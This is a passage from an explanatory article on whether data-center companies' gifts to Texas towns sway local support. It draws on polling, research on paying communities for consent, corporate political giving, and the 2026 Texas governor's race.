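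Henson still thinks attitudes toward AI contribute to the opposition, especially among people who have never lived near a data center. In the June poll, 49 percent of Texas voters expected AI to hurt the economy and 29 percent expected it to help. The groups most pessimistic about AI were often the ones most opposed to data centers, but the poll didn't ask why people were opposed, so this is only a correlation. If Henson is right, part of the objection is to AI itself, which a local gift can't change.

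A post from Harvard's Salata Institute, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), describes polling that suggests many Americans care more about how a data center might change life in their community than about their power bills. Community spending is better suited to addressing that concern, since a renovated pool does improve life in a town, though it doesn't reduce noise from the data center's cooling fans.

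Some polling is more encouraging for companies willing to pay. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, surveyed 800 likely Texas voters for a memo by Brown (2026), *Texas Statewide Data Centers Polling Memo*. Brown concludes that voters want "guardrails, not a ban", and want data centers to bring jobs, local revenue and better infrastructure. However, the memo promotes Governor Greg Abbott's plan for the industry. Respondents who like the idea of infrastructure improvements may also still vote against the data center that would fund them.

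### Why these polls miss the towns that got money

A statewide poll reaches almost nobody in the places where companies have spent the most per person. The expected number of respondents from a town is:

respondents = 1,200 × town's population ÷ state's population

With about 31 million people in Texas, that comes to:

Temple: 1,200 × 96,000 ÷ 31,000,000 ≈ 3.7

Hall County: 1,200 × 2,827 ÷ 31,000,000 ≈ 0.1

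A typical poll would include about four people from Temple. It would take around nine such polls to include one person from Hall County, and that person might not live in the town of Turkey.

The rural poll results are weak evidence of whether the money changed opinion. The share of rural voters who were strongly opposed fell from 50 percent in June to 44 percent in August. If a fifth of the sample was rural, or 240 people, the margin of error for that group would be more than 6 points in each poll and about 9 points for the change between them, so the drop could be due to chance. Most of those voters also live in places that received none of the money.

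A better study would survey a town before and after a gift, along with a similar town that had a data center planned but got no gift:

effect of the gift = change in the town with it − change in the town without it

Suppose support fell from 35 to 30 percent in a town that received a gift and from 35 to 22 percent in a similar town that didn't. The gift would have worked, because support would have fallen 8 points more without it. A rise or fall in support in Temple therefore couldn't show by itself whether Rowan's $38 million had worked.

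This is hard to do well in small towns. With 400 interviews per town in each survey round, the estimate would be uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the study could easily miss an effect of 8 points. The town of Turkey has too few adults for 400 interviews. Researchers would have to combine results from many towns, ideally with a lottery to decide which towns get grants first. A company like Rowan, which names new recipients every quarter, could arrange that at little cost.

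### When payment lowers support

The best-known evidence on paying for local consent comes from Switzerland. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports a 1993 survey of 305 residents by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee. They asked whether people would accept a proposed storage site for low- and medium-level nuclear waste in their community if the federal parliament chose it, and 50.8 percent said yes. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if every resident received between $2,175 and $6,525 a year, with the amount varying by group. Support fell to 24.6 percent, and the larger payments won no more support than the smaller ones.

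Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many residents had been willing to accept the site out of civic duty, since the country's waste had to go somewhere, and that offering money turned that duty into a transaction. They found little support for the alternative explanation that a large payment made people think the site was more dangerous.

The Swiss result is a good reason not to assume that money raises support, but it is weak evidence that money would halve support in Texas. Few people feel a duty to host a private company's servers, so a payment would have less goodwill to undermine. The Swiss offer went to individuals, whereas a Texas town usually gets something everyone can use, which may look less like a bribe. The survey question was also hypothetical, and people may respond differently to real money.

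Wind farms are closer to the Texas case because private companies build them in rural places and often pay the neighbors. Ben Hoen and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed 1,705 people living within five miles of American wind turbines for *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors*, published in 2019. Fifty-seven percent had a positive attitude toward their local project and 8 percent a negative one. People who had received compensation tended to be more positive, and so did people who thought the planning process had been fair.

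Some of that link probably runs the other way, because landowners who like wind power are more willing to lease land for turbines, and so to be paid. The survey also left out communities that had blocked a proposed wind farm. Data centers also differ from wind farms in who gets the money. A wind farm may lease land from dozens of families for decades, while a data center company can buy one large tract from a single seller. The families next door to that tract hear the noise but get no lease income, and they may not see a grant to the high school as payment.

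British research suggests that people can see the same payment very differently. In *Good Neighbours, Public Relations and Bribes* (2010), Noel Cass and colleagues found that people used all three of the title's terms to describe community funds from renewable energy projects. A payment that every developer makes by a known formula is easier to see as a fair share than one offered shortly before a vote.

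Pollsters could test the effect of payments with the method Change Research used to test its wording. They could describe the same data center to everyone, offer randomly chosen groups a water tower, a cash payment, a quieter cooling system or nothing, and compare the answers. Including the cooling system would show whether people prefer a smaller burden to more compensation for it.

### Giving that follows political power

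Officials may respond to a gift even if residents don't. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, a 2020 paper by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, looked for signs of this in Congress by tracking grants from the charitable foundations of large American corporations to nonprofits in each congressional district. Grants to a district rose when its representative joined a committee that mattered to the company, and fell for a while when a representative left Congress. The companies' open political donations followed the same pattern. The researchers estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated, an amount 2.5 times the companies' yearly donations through political action committees.

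Their design gives strong evidence of motive, because a committee assignment in Washington shouldn't change how much a food bank back home needs. It doesn't show that any representative voted differently. The 6.3 percent also can't simply be applied to the $343 million in Texas. Much of that money seems to be for infrastructure near the donor's own site, where a company has business reasons to spend that a national foundation doesn't.

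Researchers could run a similar test in Texas. A developer needs local officials most before they vote on an abatement, a rezoning or a water contract, so politically motivated giving should peak before those votes and drop afterward. Temple would be a good place to look because in September 2026 its council approved the tax break for Rowan's last planned data center there. If Rowan's quarterly grants continue at the same level in 2027 and 2028, that would count against a purely political motive.

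*Hall of Mirrors* (2021), a second study by Bertrand and colleagues, is relevant to whether recipients become dependent. It covers public comments on proposed federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a company donated to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' were. The agencies' discussion of the final rule was also closer to the company's comments when nonprofits it had funded also commented. Regulators may have thought these nonprofits were independent.

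This applies most directly to chambers of commerce and economic development groups, which speak at public meetings and have accepted grants from developers in both Bell and Medina counties. It applies much less to Meals on Wheels, which is unlikely to be asked about a rezoning. A simple remedy would be for speakers at a hearing to disclose any money their organization has received from the applicant.

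### Gifts accepted and refused

In several places, the main decision came before the gift. Hall County's commissioners approved Lancium's abatement in June 2025, and the Tribune counted Turkey's tower among payments made in the year before October 2026. In Michigan, Saline Township had already settled a lawsuit with the data center's developer when the companies offered the neighboring city of Saline $10 million for its recreation center. The offer came by phone at 8 p.m. on the Friday before the groundbreaking, according to Hoplamazian in *Want an animal shelter?*. These gifts can't have caused the decisions unless officials expected the money.

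Saline's mayor, Brian Marl, saw the offer as an obvious attempt by the companies to win residents' favor but doubted that it had been "game-changing locally". Residents were still calling and meeting with him to try to stop the project.

The money did not end the argument in Texas either. When Temple's council took up the $38 million in September, residents disputed how much of it was new. In Ellis County, a resident responded to the $15 million animal shelter by asking what Compass would want in return, and the company's proposed abatement came off the agenda. Neither case shows what residents who didn't speak thought, because people who speak at hearings are usually those who feel most strongly.

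Temple's council approved Rowan's tax break along with the infrastructure deal, so members may have voted for the infrastructure, the data center or both. The council was hardly hostile to begin with, since it had approved a water agreement with Rowan in March, months before the $38 million.

The clearest refusal comes from Rock, a rural community in Osage County, Oklahoma, where Google wanted to build a data center nearby. Kate Franko, a company representative, had called data centers "a golden ticket for communities across America". The fire chief, Charley Pearson, told a packed hearing that the project would endanger residents and recalled standing in the road with parents whose children had died in car wrecks. Nicol (2026) reports in *'Thanks, but no Thanks,' Rural OK Fire Chief Says* that Franko later called to offer the volunteer fire department $250,000, which Pearson turned down.

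The sum was larger than the department's annual budget, Hoplamazian writes. Pearson turned it down because taking it would have risked "the public's support." That concern is practical as well as moral, since a volunteer fire department relies on residents to volunteer and raise money, and losing their goodwill over one large check could leave it worse off. Lytle's firefighters accepted $300,000 from Rowan. The departments may have decided differently because of how strongly people around each station felt. Refusals are more newsworthy than acceptances, so they are probably overrepresented in the coverage.

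A county that resists a company's offer can be left out of the deal. Steve Talburt, an Osage County commissioner, said Google offered the county a few hundred thousand dollars a year in place of taxes. When the commissioners pushed back, the company left the county out of the tax agreement, while the city of Sand Springs, which had annexed the site, negotiated its own deal. A contractor for Google later asked Talburt what would smooth things over and offered extra money for schools or infrastructure, which he declined.

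The offer in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, comes closest to the Swiss experiment. NorthPoint Development has proposed paying $10,000 to every household if the township allows it to build a data center for Amazon. Some residents have called that a bribe. The sum is large compared with the cost of Turkey's tower, which was about $1,060 per resident of Hall County. Unlike the Swiss offer, it isn't described as a yearly payment. A vote there would be more informative than any of the Texas cases, because residents know exactly what they would get and have to accept.

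Taxes may persuade officials more than gifts do. In Ellendale, North Dakota, a town of 1,100, Mayor Don Flaherty held no formal negotiations with the developer, Applied Digital. The data center has more than tripled the town's tax base, and Flaherty calls this kind of project "the answer for rural America". He holds this view despite torn-up roads, a constant hum, and rents that have doubled in some cases and pushed families out.

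### Consent and compensation

Critics of these gifts object that a company shouldn't be able to buy a community's consent. A poor town that needs a water tower may accept a data center that a rich town would refuse. Officials are supposed to judge a project by its effects on water, noise and taxes, and a gift gives them a reason to overlook those effects. The people who benefit may not be the ones who live with the noise, as Saline Township's supervisor complained when the money went to the city.

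The argument for paying is that people who bear a cost for everyone else's benefit should be compensated. Texans across the state use cloud computing, but only a few live next to a substation and cooling fans. Forbidding the payments wouldn't make a poor town richer or move the data center elsewhere. Suzanne Bellsnyder, the Panhandle publisher, told the Tribune that data centers are "an opportunity for rural communities that are living in the margin", San Angelo LIVE! reported.

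The strength of the objection depends on whether the county can refuse what the company wants. A Texas county can't refuse a data center on its merits, so a gift can't buy its permission, and turning the money down may leave residents with the same project but without the money. Osage County's experience illustrates that risk. The objection is much stronger for tax abatements, which a county can refuse. In the earlier example of a $1 billion data center, a $3 million gift that tipped the vote would save the company $21.4 million in county tax.

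Hoplamazian writes that anti-bribery laws leave local governments little room to openly trade a project's approval for gifts or money. Governments can still sign binding agreements for benefits connected to the harm a project may cause, such as limits on water use or money for the emergency services it will rely on. By that standard, a lazy river is harder to defend than radios for the firefighters who would respond to alarms at the campus.

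Such agreements don't remove the imbalance in bargaining power. Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, said the evidence that they leave communities better off is mixed, especially in smaller towns, which struggle to hold developers to their promises. It would be fairer still if companies owed the payment however officials voted, because nobody could then mistake it for the price of a vote. Few companies have a reason to volunteer for that, so it would probably require a state law setting the amount.

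### The industry's political spending

While companies were giving to towns, the industry was also trying to influence opinion across the state. After San Marcos's council voted down a rezoning 5 to 2 in February 2026, Abbott's office called in data center representatives. An aide warned them to improve their public messaging or risk losing political support, three people who knew about the conversation told The Texas Tribune (2026). Within weeks, Texas Connects, a nonprofit the Data Center Coalition had put together, released a video promoting the industry's jobs, taxes and low water use. Any study of the gifts would have to separate their effect from that of the advertising.

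The aide's warning is also some evidence of a political motive for the spending, since the industry knew by spring that public opinion threatened its position in Austin. But the aide reportedly asked for better messaging, not for community projects such as water towers, and some of the spending had already begun.

Data center-related donors gave Abbott about $9 million between July 2025 and October 2026, about 13 percent of what his campaign raised in that time, according to a Tribune analysis republished as The Gilmer Mirror's *Greg Abbott raked in $9 million from data center-related donors* (2026). Reporters checked every donor who gave at least $25,000. About $4.9 million came from people and companies that develop, own or operate data centers. The other $4.1 million came from donors with looser ties. Almost half of that came from the investor Jeff Yass, best known in Texas for supporting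 school vouchers, and the real estate developer Edward Roski Jr., who each gave $1 million and may have had other reasons to do so.

Abbott became tougher on the industry as the money came in. Donors gave $1.5 million in June, the month Abbott proposed ending the sales tax exemption, and $2.8 million in August, when Abbott paused approvals for new grid connections. They may have hoped to soften the rules, or they may have preferred Abbott to an opponent who promised stricter ones. A campaign spokesman called the Tribune's reporting a "disingenuous attempt to manufacture controversy".

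A super PAC funded by Meta spent nearly $174,000 supporting David Cook, a Republican from Mansfield running for the state Senate, and Cook responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Love (2026) reports in *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* that Attorney General Ken Paxton received thousands of dollars from the industry for his U.S. Senate campaign while Hood County was waiting for his opinion on its proposed moratorium. These contributions are a clearer conflict of interest than most gifts to a fire department, but they don't show that the money affected his opinion.

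### Abbott's pause and Hinojosa's election

Abbott's restrictions began with recommendations to lawmakers in June 2026, Martinez reported. In August, he paused grid connections pending a state audit of the projects. Critics wanted a special legislative session instead, according to KERA News' *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026). In *Data center audit lacks specifics*, Cobler (2026) reported that policy experts doubted the audit would slow construction much, since it came with few details and the industry welcomed it.

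In September, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits for data center projects until the companies had completed audits by ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board. He had told ABC in August that data centers "got the backlash they deserve" for failing to win over communities at the start. If he is right, the companies' gifts came too late or were the wrong kind of effort. But he was also a candidate explaining a change of position.

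In July, Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative from Austin, called for a moratorium on data centers until lawmakers passed new protections. *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (Gina for Texas, 2026) quotes her as saying that residents "have no power" over the projects. She made the issue central to the last weeks of her campaign for governor and defeated Abbott on November 3. *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race* (Kearney and Crooks, 2026) calls her win a dramatic upset.

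*Democrats' Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform* (Martin and Baddour, 2026) attributes the Democrats' success partly to public anger over data centers. The August poll gives that view some support, since 45 percent of voters disapproved of state leaders' handling of the issue and 24 percent approved. Hinojosa also gained in the suburbs between June and August. But over the same period, Abbott's support rose from 55 to 61 percent among rural voters, who opposed data centers just as strongly. And 29 percent of voters named prices or the economy as the state's most important problem. The election therefore can't be read as a verdict on data centers alone, and even less as one on the companies' gifts, which no candidate made a campaign issue.

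The mood was similar in other states. On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 measures related to data centers and backed restrictions or bans in the vast majority, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026).

Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, when the legislature meets. *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that the moratorium would last until lawmakers act. Before the election, Hinojosa said it would cover any new permits, so projects that already have permits could presumably continue. The Data Center Coalition says its members will keep building, and President Trump has said he will work with states that want the projects, according to *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (The Dispute Index, 2026).

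Public Citizen said the state environmental commission had kept issuing data center permits despite Abbott's existing pause, while the commission said it was following the order, The Texas Tribune reported. The commission then shut down its online permit filing system after watchdog groups raised concerns. Local incentives have also continued. By mid-November, the city of Starbase, in South Texas, had scheduled a hearing on a possible tax abatement for a data center and power plant.

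The laws Hinojosa wants would end subsidies for data centers, ban nondisclosure agreements and make a water contract unenforceable if it threatened a community's supply. They would also give Texans "a seat at the table" in deciding whether a data center comes to their community. If that meant a county could reject a project, developers would need its consent to build, not just to get a tax abatement. Payments could then influence whether a data center gets built at all, and counties could ask for much more.
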